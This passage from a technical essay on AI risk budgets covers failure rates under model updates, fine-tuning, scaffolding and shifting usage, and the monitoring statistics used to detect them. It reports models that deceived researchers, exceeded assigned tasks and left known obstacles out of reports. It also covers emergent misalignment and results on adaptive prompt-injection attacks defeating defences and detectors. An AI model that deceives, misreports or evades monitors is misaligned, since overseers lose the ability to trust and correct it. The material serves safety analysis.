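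A strict risk budget has to exclude changes far smaller than a 3% drop in quality. If ordinary release tests can miss a drop that large, they cannot show that a failure rate of one in a billion has stayed below two in a billion.

Side effects can also pass from one version to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. The company had accidentally rewarded such metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but mentions rose again in GPT-5.5 because its training had begun before the company found the cause. OpenAI thinks reusing models'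 own responses as training data can reinforce such habits. A dangerous habit could spread the same way, and would be harder to notice if it appeared only in rare situations.

An operator can't assume that a newer version has a lower failure rate, or that an improvement in one kind of safety extends to another. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a report that the next planned version, GPT-6.1 Astra, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI cancelled its release. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that the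 model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and that its resistance to jailbreaks had declined, so the company had to adjust when it refuses requests.

### Weaker safety behaviour after narrow training

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use, can also weaken a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples from general instruction data, picked either at random or because their effect on the weights conflicted least with safety. Before fine-tuning, the aligned models complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. The chosen examples did less damage than the random ones, but models fine-tuned on them still complied with more than 52% of the requests.

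The damage depends heavily on the model and the training. In the change-envelope experiments, the medical update altered only 1.4% to 2.1% of decisions about whether to refuse unsafe requests, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% from numerical noise. That update trained models to choose an answer letter, which may be why it affected their responses to requests less. The choice of examples matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on selected harmless examples that resembled harmful data in its internal representations degraded safety.

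In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a model simply losing its tendency to refuse harmful requests. It notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to give harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training generalises so widely.

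*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it consistently when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. The effect was concentrated in the largest models. Since later versions are often larger, the ten models without a consistent effect do not reassure me much. The models also mastered the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early could often avoid the problem. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found broad misalignment in models that process images as well as text, and warns that repeated rounds of fine-tuning may compound it.

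These studies measure how often models comply with harmful requests or give misaligned answers, which is different from how often a deployed system fails. A bank's payment agent, for example, may never be asked for help with a weapon. But if the operator's safety argument relies on the model refusing certain commands, the operator has reason to test those refusals again after even harmless fine-tuning.

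### When the same errors do more harm

*Capability drift*, a change in what a system can do, can raise the failure rate even if the model errs no more often than before. A serious failure usually requires both a wrong action and the means for that action to cause harm, and new permissions, tools and skills add to those means.

Suppose the specified failure is a large payment to the wrong recipient. An agent drafts payments and picks the wrong recipient once in 100,000 drafts. A clerk checks every draft and misses one such error in 10,000, so the failure rate is one in a billion. If the operator then lets the agent send payments without the clerk, the rate rises to one in 100,000. The model is no worse at choosing recipients, but the system now uses up its 1% lifetime budget in 1,000 payments, which takes about 2.4 hours at 10,000 payments a day.

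Greater skill can have the same effect. Suppose an agent tries to get around a security control in one step out of 10 million, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The failure rate is again one in a billion steps. If a new version tries just as often but succeeds half the time, its failure rate is 50 in a billion, and the risk over the remaining 6 million steps is about 26%. To restore the old rate, the developer would have to make attempts 50 times rarer.

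More capable models make fewer ordinary mistakes, so growing capability can lower the risk of failures that come from incompetence. But it raises the risk of failures that require competence, such as a successful cyberattack. It can also make possible new kinds of harm that fall outside the definition of the specified failure, and the original budget does not cover these.

An *inability argument* claims that a system is safe because it could not cause unacceptable harm even if it tried, so the argument can stop holding as the system changes. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how a developer might support one. A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm, identifies dangerous strategies and designs easier tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do. If the system fails the easier tasks even after fine-tuning on them, the developer infers that it can't carry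 out the strategies. The argument also assumes that the system will remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment, and each update puts that assumption in doubt.

In the security example, an inability argument relies on the chance that an attempt succeeds being close to zero, so the developer doesn't need to know how often the system would try. Once the argument expires, the developer does need to know this and may have little evidence about it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected developers to rely on inability at first and predicted that systems would eventually cross dangerous capability thresholds. Developers would then have to argue that a system will not use its dangerous capabilities to cause unacceptable harm, which is harder to establish and becomes necessary when the possible harm is growing.

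GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" cybersecurity threshold, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model at this threshold can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the strongest cyber capabilities. Because such a model may be able to carry out these attacks, a low failure rate has to come from its behaviour and its safeguards.

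### New scaffolding and the number of steps

New scaffolding can raise or lower the failure rate without retraining. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a 750-task test of embodied agents, such as robots, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did. It also cites an automated search for safer ways to combine several agents, which improved measured safety by 79.4%.

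Scaffolding also changes the number of steps. A chatbot answering a question may take one consequential step or none, while an agent given the same request may search files, run commands and send messages. InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files that contained 234,760 tool calls, or about 34 per session. Many of those calls only read a file, so not all would count as consequential.

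In the running example, 10,000 users each trigger one consequential step a day, and the remaining 6 million steps would take 600 days. Suppose new scaffolding makes 34 tool calls per session and a tenth of them are consequential. The system then takes 34,000 consequential steps a day, or about 20 million in those 600 days. At one failure in a billion steps, the risk over the period rises from 0.6% to about 2%. If the scaffolding also doubles the failure rate per step, the risk rises to about 4%. Zhao's experiments give a reason to expect some increase in the rate per step, since models failed more often per step on longer tasks.

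To keep both the retirement date and the budget, the operator would need a failure rate of about 0.3 in a billion. Otherwise the operator could retire the system after about 176 days, or require human approval for most of the new actions. Approval reduces the risk only if the approver sees what the action will do. If one approved command can start a thousand payments, the operator has to count that command as a thousand steps.

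## How changing users and adapting attackers change the failure rate

An operator can leave the model, its tools and its permissions alone and still see the failure rate rise, because the rate depends on what people ask the system to do. Sort the system's inputs into kinds. Write w_k for the share of steps that involve kind k, and p_k for the failure rate on that kind. The overall rate is the weighted sum:

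p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + …

Suppose 1% of the steps in the running example are hard requests. The system fails on one in 10 million of these and almost never fails on the rest. The average failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.0000001, or one in a billion, which just meets the budget. If the share of hard requests rises to 5%, the failure rate rises to five in a billion, and a 1% risk budget lasts 2 million steps instead of 10 million. If the share rises only after the first 4 million steps, the remaining 0.6% lasts another 1.2 million steps, or 120 days instead of the planned 600.

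The system's failure rate has not risen on any kind of request. To stay within the budget whatever people ask, the system would need a failure rate of one in a billion on every kind, so the developer would have to make it a hundred times safer on the hard requests.

### Recalculating reliability for a new mix of uses

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, and they call the list of shares an *operational profile*. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines it as a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used. In one of Musa's examples, which Colorado State University (2020) uses in lecture slides, voice calls make up 74% of a telephone service's operations, and recovery from a failure makes up one operation in a million.

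Rare operations can dominate the risk. If recovery makes up one in a million operations and goes seriously wrong once in a thousand times, it adds one in a billion to the failure rate, which is the running example's whole allowance. If outages make recovery a hundred times more common, it adds one in 10 million, although it is still only 0.01% of operations. A million tests that follow the original profile would include only about one recovery, too few to measure how often it fails.

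Retesting a large system every time its profile changes is expensive. Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, proposed simulating failures under the new profile instead. Engineers estimate how many faults each part of the program contained before testing and subtract the ones they have found. They also record how long each part takes to run and how often a fault in it causes a failure. The simulation then draws operations at random from the new profile to estimate when the remaining faults would cause failures.

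In Wohlin's worked example, the software has met a requirement of 50 time units between failures under the old usage profile, and engineers have fixed seven of an estimated 15 faults. Under the new profile, the first simulated failure comes after 10.25 time units, and the next five gaps between failures are all 30 units or shorter. The software therefore needs more testing before the usage changes. Wohlin expected the original estimate to be too optimistic after such a change, because engineers test most thoroughly the parts they expect to be used most. He acknowledged that only experience could show whether the recalculated figure was right.

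*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) uses a worst-case argument that doesn't require estimating how often each fault causes a failure. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, the probability that it stays hidden for T tests and then appears on the next is λ(1 − λ)^T. This is always below 1/(eT), because a frequent fault would probably have appeared already and a rare one adds little. If there are N faults and each is repaired as soon as it appears, the failure probability after T tests is below N/(eT). For a single fault, reaching a bound of one in a billion takes about 370 million tests.

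Bishop then rescales the bound according to how much more often each stretch of code runs under the new profile. Suppose a small program has two branches of equal length, and testers send 99% of the tests down one of them. If users later split evenly between the two, the bound rises by a factor of about 17. For a program that decides when to shut down a reactor, switching between three input distributions multiplied the bound by 0.9 to about 346. The largest increase came from testing on central values and then operating at the extremes. Bishop also calculated a ceiling that holds for any profile, which was 6.6 times the original bound if the test inputs were uniformly random.

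The rescaling assumes that a fault's failure rate changes only in proportion to how often its code runs. Bishop points out that this is wrong if the inputs that trigger the fault become more common while the code runs just as often. A language model performs nearly the same calculation on every input, so the method would show almost no change even if its users changed completely. An operator of an AI system has to sort inputs by content instead and assume that the failure rate for each kind of input stays the same.

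### Gradual change and feedback

That assumption is most plausible when the users change gradually. For example, customers of a payment agent may start with domestic invoices and later send more foreign ones. The operator can sample the traffic, estimate the new shares and put them into the formula. Shares are much easier to measure than rare failures. If hard requests rise from 1% to 5% of traffic, a sample of 1,000 requests will contain about 50 of them instead of 10. The calculation fails if a request belongs to no existing kind, or if the requests within a kind become harder.

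Sometimes the system itself causes the change. *Performative Prediction* (2020) formalized predictions that alter what they predict. For instance, a bank may charge higher interest to customers its model rates as likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes congested. Drivers who grow more aggressive around self-driving cars are another case.

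Feedback makes the shares in the formula depend on the version in use. Suppose an update halves the failure rate on hard requests to one in 20 million. Users notice the improvement and send more hard requests, raising their share of all requests from 1% to 4%. The overall failure rate is now two in a billion, twice the rate before the update. A test on the old mix of requests would have given a rate of 0.5 in a billion.

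Developers commonly respond to such shifts by retraining on the new data, which may cause another shift. This process might end at a *performatively stable* version, which is the best one for the inputs that its own deployment produces, so retraining on them changes nothing. It might also end at a *performatively optimal* version, which has the lowest risk when every version is judged on the inputs it would produce. Repeated retraining reaches a stable version if the training objective and the users' reactions meet certain mathematical conditions, but that version may not be the safest.

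A stable version can still exceed a risk budget. To check whether it does, the operator needs the failure rate on the inputs that result from releasing that version. The operator can observe those inputs only after release, and predicting them earlier requires a good model of how users will react. In the basic theory, people also react to each version as if it were the first, but trust in a real product builds up over years.

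### Why an attacker has no fixed success rate

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that attacks also fit this framework, which they compare to a *Stackelberg game*, where one player commits to a move and the other responds. But an attacker looks for failures on purpose, whereas drivers avoiding traffic have no interest in making the navigation system fail.

The most common example for agents is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. Such attacks can't be treated as one more kind of input, with a share w and a success rate p, because attempts don't behave like repeated draws from one distribution, a success affects later attempts, and the choice of attack depends on the defence.

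Repeated attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would produce at least one success in 100 attempts about 99% of the time. VentureBeat reports that attacks on its successor, Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, when independence would make success practically certain. This is probably because some situations repeatedly resist a given attacker while others are easy to exploit. The average failure rate then describes neither kind of situation, and an attacker who finds an easy target has no reason to return to the hard ones.

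Attackers can also reuse a weakness and share it. Anthropic points out that if an attack works, the same malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) notes that people with no harmful intent may find and publish a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's refusals, which others then use. If a hidden instruction succeeds one time in ten, a system with a 10% chance of reading it once has a 1% chance of being compromised by it, which uses up a 1% lifetime budget.

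Replacing a model may not stop the attacks developed against it. Anthropic tests its newer models with browser attacks that it developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and some of these attacks still succeed when the additional safeguards are off.

Attackers also choose their attacks in response to the defence. Suppose a filter stops 999 out of 1,000 known attacks. Its failure rate is one in a thousand only if attackers pick among the thousand at random. Someone who can find out which attack gets through will use it every time, so the failure rate will be close to the highest p_k they can find, rather than the average.

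Failure rates can sometimes be forecast even when attackers adapt. Insurers price burglary, for example, although burglars choose their targets. With many attackers of similar skill and a defence that changes slowly, the total number of successes may be fairly steady for a while. That could support a forecast for next month, but it gives little support to a figure of one in a billion over three years, because a single published weakness can raise the rate by orders of magnitude overnight.

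### Results on fixed and adaptive attacks

Since 2025, several groups have tested the same defences against both a fixed list of attacks and *adaptive* attacks, which the attacker refines using the system's responses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and human testers as a group succeeded every time.

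*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences across five models. One filter blocked all the fixed attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Of five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent remained effective against the adaptive ones. Progent restricts which actions an agent may take and does not rely on recognising malicious text.

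The average difference between fixed and adaptive attacks is smaller than the worst cases suggest. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack against each defence and averaged the success rates over the defences. The average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the defences that did best on the fixed tests let through up to 50.0% of adaptive attacks. The adaptive tests used 40 cases that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so these percentages do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

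A detector can fail even when an attacker makes no attempt to evade it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes a detector for unsafe inputs and reports an adaptive attack that targeted only the model's refusals. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful behaviours with one model and 94% with another, and the detector flagged none of them. The paper therefore claims only that the detector catches new unsafe inputs from people who are not adapting to the defence. It adds that a detector can be good at ranking unsafe inputs above safe ones on a fixed test and still miss attacks designed to stay below its alarm threshold.

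The pattern also appears in frontier models. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of attacks collected from public competitions, an attacker got past Claude Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time, and 0.3% of the time in coding tasks. In a separate coding test, an automated attacker that had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 scenarios. When probes inspected incoming data for injected instructions, it succeeded in 2.05% of attempts, and at least once in 18 scenarios.

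The measured failure rate of a single model can change a lot between reports. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it reported that the automated attacker had succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts and broken 13 of 40 scenarios. The later report on Fable 5.1 gives 2.68% and 27 scenarios for Opus 5, while the figure for Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at about 0.3%. The rise may not be the result of a better attacker, because the test setup also changed, and some requests in the later tests went to an older model. But an operator who had used 0.56% in a risk calculation would have had to multiply it by almost five.

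Numbers published on the same date can measure different things. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, measured against known attacks, with the 31.5% success rate that Anthropic published for an adaptive attacker across 129 browser environments. Subtracting OpenAI's score from 1 gives 0.037, but that figure is not comparable to Anthropic's 31.5% because the two tests used different kinds of attack.

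Anthropic argues that the high adaptive figures come from conditions that deliberately favour the attacker, who optimises against the exact scenarios in the test and gets many attempts. It adds that a real attacker usually does not know the target deployment and risks detection with every try. This is a fair objection to reading 9.26% as a forecast, although it applies less to the tests by Ma and colleagues. Their attacker also gets repeated tries, but does not know which defence is running or what the user has asked for, and learns only whether an attempt succeeded.

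Layered safeguards can also resist attacks much better than the model alone. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 without additional safeguards, and in none when the company added both probes and a filter on the agent's actions. At ten attempts per scenario, all 1,290 attempts against the added safeguards failed. That is far too few attempts to support a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion.

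To use an attack success rate in a budget, the operator has to multiply it by how often the system meets an attack. Suppose every successful attack counts as the specified failure. At Fable 5.1's success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt on the fixed benchmark, the system in the running example could meet an attack on one step in a million, or ten times in its life, and stay within its budget. At the adaptive attacker's 2.05%, the limit would be one attack in about 20 million steps, which is twice the 10 million steps the system takes in its life.

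User habits also affect these figures. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the content an agent reads determine what it does, as in a request to deal with everything in an inbox. As people come to trust agents and give them vaguer instructions, attacks can succeed more often even if attackers' methods don't improve.

### Worst-case bounds and models of attacker effort

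Developers can avoid estimating how often attacks will succeed by limiting the harm that any input an attacker chooses could cause. Suppose a payment agent can pay only recipients on a list that a clerk maintains, and separate software enforces the list. The agent cannot pay anyone who is not on the list, whatever it reads. The remaining risks are that the list is wrong, that the software fails to enforce it, or that the agent makes wrong payments to people on it.

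Such a bound assumes that the designer can specify in advance which actions are acceptable, and that the agent has no other route to the money. Both assumptions are plausible for payments, but much less so for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, where a rule strict enough to prevent all harm may also block most of the agent's work. Ma and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested were either insecure or made the agent considerably less useful. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees "challenging" and expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

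OpenAI instead tries to find weaknesses before attackers do. It trained an automated attacker that can see the browser agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, and it uses successful attacks to retrain the agent and improve the surrounding safeguards. The company argues that this makes attacks increasingly difficult and costly. Estimating the risk from that argument requires modeling how much effort attackers will put in and how quickly the developer can repair a weakness.

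Clymer and colleagues show how such a model could work for people who misuse an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long it takes. Suppose a project that would take a novice 60 days with an unprotected assistant requires another 90 days of evading safeguards. Only someone willing to spend 150 days then has the same chance of success. Experts estimate how many people try each year and how long they persist, which gives:

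expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

The model assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that attempts are independent, but a shared weakness undermines both assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose conservative values. The model also covers only novices with less than $30,000, and it requires a red team at least as capable as those novices.

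The paper simulates the sudden discovery of a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. In its example, the yearly risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, because each harmful project takes a long time. A developer who promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The paper leaves open what to do about harms that take a few days or less.

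An agent that sends payments can cause harm in seconds. Suppose attackers find five serious weaknesses during the running example's 1,000-day life, and each creates a 1% chance per day of the specified failure until the operator repairs it. If every repair takes 30 days, the lifetime risk is about 78%. The hypothetical developer in the safety case retrains its models on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. If each repair took that long, the risk would still be about 5%. To stay within 1%, the operator would have to notice and repair each weakness in under five hours, which would leave nothing in the budget for other causes of failure. Each repair is also an update, and the operator would have little time to check what else it changed.

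## Detecting a higher failure rate between updates

An operator who has to repair a weakness within five hours first has to notice it. While the system stays the same, a higher failure rate can show up only in the record of what the system does, so the operator has to watch that record continuously. This requires a statistical test designed for repeated checks, because an ordinary test becomes unreliable when repeated on growing data.

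### Why repeated looks inflate the errors of an ordinary test

An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the operator looks at the data once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Each further look is another opportunity for an extreme result to occur by chance. With ten evenly spaced looks, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with unlimited looks it approaches 100%. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe how this has misled scientists who collect data until a result becomes significant. In a survey they cite of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

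Repeatedly checking an AI system can push a monitor's error rate above its stated allowance. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a monitor that recalculated a confidence bound as up to 1,000 observations came in. The ordinary bound's error rate soon exceeded its 10% allowance, although the data's distribution had not changed. Dividing the allowance among the checks keeps the overall error rate within 10%. However, successive checks share most of their data, and a correction that ignores this makes the bounds so wide that the monitor detects real changes late.

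### Testing by betting

An *anytime-valid test* keeps its error guarantee no matter how often the operator checks the data or when the operator stops. Ramdas and colleagues explain such tests as a game in which a bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Before each observation, the bettor chooses a payoff for every possible outcome. The bets must be fair, meaning that if nothing has changed, the average payoff is at most the stake. The bettor stakes everything each time, so the payoffs multiply.

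Suppose 1% of a system's outputs have contained a minor error so far, and the operator worries that the rate may rise to 2%. The bettor can choose payoffs that double the money after an error and multiply it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, after a correct output. Each payoff is the probability of the outcome at a 2% error rate divided by its probability at 1%. If the rate is still 1%, the average payoff is

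0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

so the bet is fair. If the rate has risen to 2%, the money grows over time, and it takes about 830 outputs on average to reach 20 units.

The alarm threshold comes from *Ville's inequality*, which states that in a series of fair bets, the chance of one unit ever growing to 1/α units is at most α. In the simplest case, given in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025), the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 20 units (*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game*, 2026). The bound holds because fair bets leave bettors with at most one unit on average, even if each bettor stops on reaching 20. If more than 5% of them reached 20, their money alone would bring the average above one.

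The operator rarely knows how large a rise to bet on. Ramdas and colleagues describe the *method of mixtures*, in which the operator divides the starting money among several bets. If a third goes on each of a twofold, a tenfold and a hundredfold rise, the total is always at least a third of what the operator would have had by putting everything on the best of the three, so an alarm comes only slightly later than it would have with that bet alone.

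Betting can also estimate the error rate. Suppose a separate bettor bets against each possible value. At any moment, the values whose bettors have not yet reached 20 units form a range, and the series of these ranges is called a *confidence sequence*. With 95% probability, the true rate lies inside every range in the series, whereas an ordinary confidence interval contains the true rate with 95% probability only at one chosen moment.

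A planned retirement date makes the test slightly more sensitive. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), an operator who commits to a fixed number of observations can use an alarm threshold below 1/α, but may lose the guaranteed limit on false alarms by monitoring for longer. With or without a planned date, the guarantee covers only false alarms and doesn't ensure that the test will detect a real rise in time.

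### Ignoring harmless changes

The cases a system receives can change a lot without causing more errors, and an operator who stopped the system at every change could hardly run it. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore designed a monitor that raises an alarm only when a chosen measure of error has worsened by more than a preset tolerance. Before deployment, the operator tests the model on examples with known answers and calculates an upper bound on its error rate. During deployment, the operator learns the right answers for some or all of the cases and uses a confidence sequence to maintain a lower bound on the current error rate. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the pre-deployment upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

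In one experiment, a model trained on clean images of handwritten digits was given distorted ones, with a tolerance of a 10-point rise in the error rate. Of the distortions tested, only shifting the digits' position was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a human eye. The researchers also tried a standard detector that responds to any change in the data. It behaved much the same during a slow drift that harmed accuracy as during one that did not.

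Detectors of that kind can also become less sensitive to a change over time. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that when a detector keeps adding new observations to its comparison sample, observations from after the change make later ones look less unusual. The paper's test keeps the comparison sample fixed.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor has a related weakness when the error rate changes over time, because it tracks the average since monitoring began. If the tolerance allows the error rate to double, and the rate triples after 4 million steps, the average takes another 4 million steps to reach the limit. One solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will probably come eventually, although the average time until one is at least 1/α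 steps. To make that average at least a million steps, each bettor has to reach a million units instead of 20, which takes about 4.6 times as long.

### Monitoring with few or no known answers

An operator may not learn the right answers for months, if at all. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) instead used a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. These predictions were poor, but they still separated large errors from small ones fairly well. The monitor therefore counts the cases whose predicted error exceeds a calibrated threshold. Its false-alarm guarantee holds only if cases with a high predicted error but a low true error are no more common in use than in the calibration data, and an operator without the right answers cannot check this.

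In tests with artificial shifts, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. It detected only 48% of the harmful shifts in US census data, where models trained on one state's 2014 data predicted incomes in other states and years. About 2% of its alarms there were false.

This approach has a basic limit. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, proves that the loss of accuracy depends on how much traffic moves to inputs the model gets wrong, and no statistic can measure that without the right answers. The paper's remedy is to raise an alarm only when the data changes and the model's confidence also drops. With this rule, the share of harmless shifts that raised no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while the share of harmful shifts detected fell only from 80% to 77%.

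A few known answers help considerably. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have another model supply answers for the unlabelled cases and use the labelled ones to correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

error rate = apparent rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − apparent rate on labelled cases)

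The apparent rate is the failure rate calculated by treating the other model's answers as correct. On average, the correction removes the bias this introduces, so the false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate those answers are. More accurate answers make the estimate more precise and the alarm faster.

In one test, the researchers monitored a small language model as it answered questions. At each time step, the monitor received one question with a known answer and 15 without. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the known answers. When GPT-4.1 supplied the missing answers, the alarm came at about step 450. Even though the researchers had allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, the model had answered about 3,500 questions with its average error above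 the tolerated level by step 500.

### Changes in the mix of requests

A change that looks harmless by one measure can be dangerous by another. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news article. One shift they tested made some topics up to 100 times more common than others. Each article still looked ordinary and the models were as confident as before, so detectors based on confidence or on the models' internal representations caught the change in only 0–1% of streams.

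A simple test compared how often the model had given each answer in the last 50 cases with the usual frequencies. It detected the change in the mix of articles in 95% of streams with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 articles. When only half of the new articles came from the changed mix, it still detected the change in 80% and 86% of streams. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the intended 5%.

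The shift did not lower accuracy, so a monitor of the kind Podkopaev and Ramdas propose should not raise an alarm. But a larger share of hard requests can multiply the rate of serious failures while barely changing ordinary accuracy, so an operator with a lifetime risk budget also has to monitor the share of each kind of request.

Safeguards need monitoring too, since their inputs also change. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 combinations of classifier and shift. In 106 of them, it also raised a false alarm, either before the shift began or in a matching stream without a shift. Correct alarms took around 40 steps.

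### Why catastrophes are too rare to monitor directly

The errors in these experiments are common enough to count. But if the failure rate in the running example rises tenfold at the start of deployment, from one in a billion steps to one in 100 million, the expected wait for the first failure is still 100 million steps, ten times the system's lifetime.

A test that raises an alarm at the first failure responds to failures as early as any test can. At the original rate, it has a low chance of a false alarm over 10 million steps, about 1%. At the higher rate, it still has only a 9.5% chance of raising an alarm during the system's life, and the failure that triggers the alarm is the harm the operator wanted to prevent. A betting test tuned to a tenfold rise, with a threshold of 20, would need about 270 million steps and nearly three catastrophes to raise an alarm.

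A system's record contains almost no information about its failure rate, so better statistical methods cannot detect an increase. The system has a 99% chance of completing its life without a failure at the original rate and a 90.5% chance at the higher one.

### Counting near misses

The operator can instead count *precursors*, which are less serious events that sometimes lead to the failure. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate AI agents, includes the rate of unsafe actions among the measures for monitoring them in use. If m is the probability of a precursor at each step, and c is the probability that a precursor becomes a failure, then:

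p = m × c

For the payment agent whose drafts a clerk checks, m is the one-in-100,000 chance that a draft names the wrong recipient, and c is the one-in-10,000 chance that the clerk misses the error. Every wrong draft that the clerk catches is a near miss. At 10,000 drafts a day, near misses occur about once every ten days, or about 100 times in the system's life.

If the agent's error rate rises tenfold, near misses occur daily. By counting them, the betting test tuned to this rise takes about 2.7 days to raise an alarm. It would need 270 million steps if it counted failures instead.

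All of this depends on c staying the same. Suppose an attacker forges invoices so convincing that the clerk misses one wrong payment in 100 instead of one in 10,000. The agent makes as many errors as before, so the clerk still catches about one every ten days, but the failure rate is a hundred times higher. If the clerk becomes careless, the number of recorded near misses falls slightly, which an operator might mistake for an improvement.

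The operator can test the clerk by inserting fake wrong payments, but the clerk would have to catch about 30,000 in a row to show with 95% confidence that c is at most one in 10,000. The result also applies only to errors that resemble the fakes. A precursor closer to the failure has a larger c, which is easier to measure, but such precursors are rarer and each one carries more risk. If one near miss in a hundred became a failure, a single near miss would carry a 1% risk of failure, equal to the whole budget.

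In the guaranteed-safe framework, the operator can also monitor the world model. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) studies tests of whether the real environment still matches the model behind a proof. A model learned from limited data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so testing one exact model is uninformative, and the paper concentrates on robust models, which allow for a range of possible environments. Such a test can use ordinary events as evidence at every step, but an environment can fit the model in ordinary situations and still differ from it in the rare situation that leads to a catastrophe.

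### How detection delay spends the budget

Until the operator notices a rise and responds, the system runs at the higher rate:

risk taken = new failure rate × (steps until the alarm + steps until the response)

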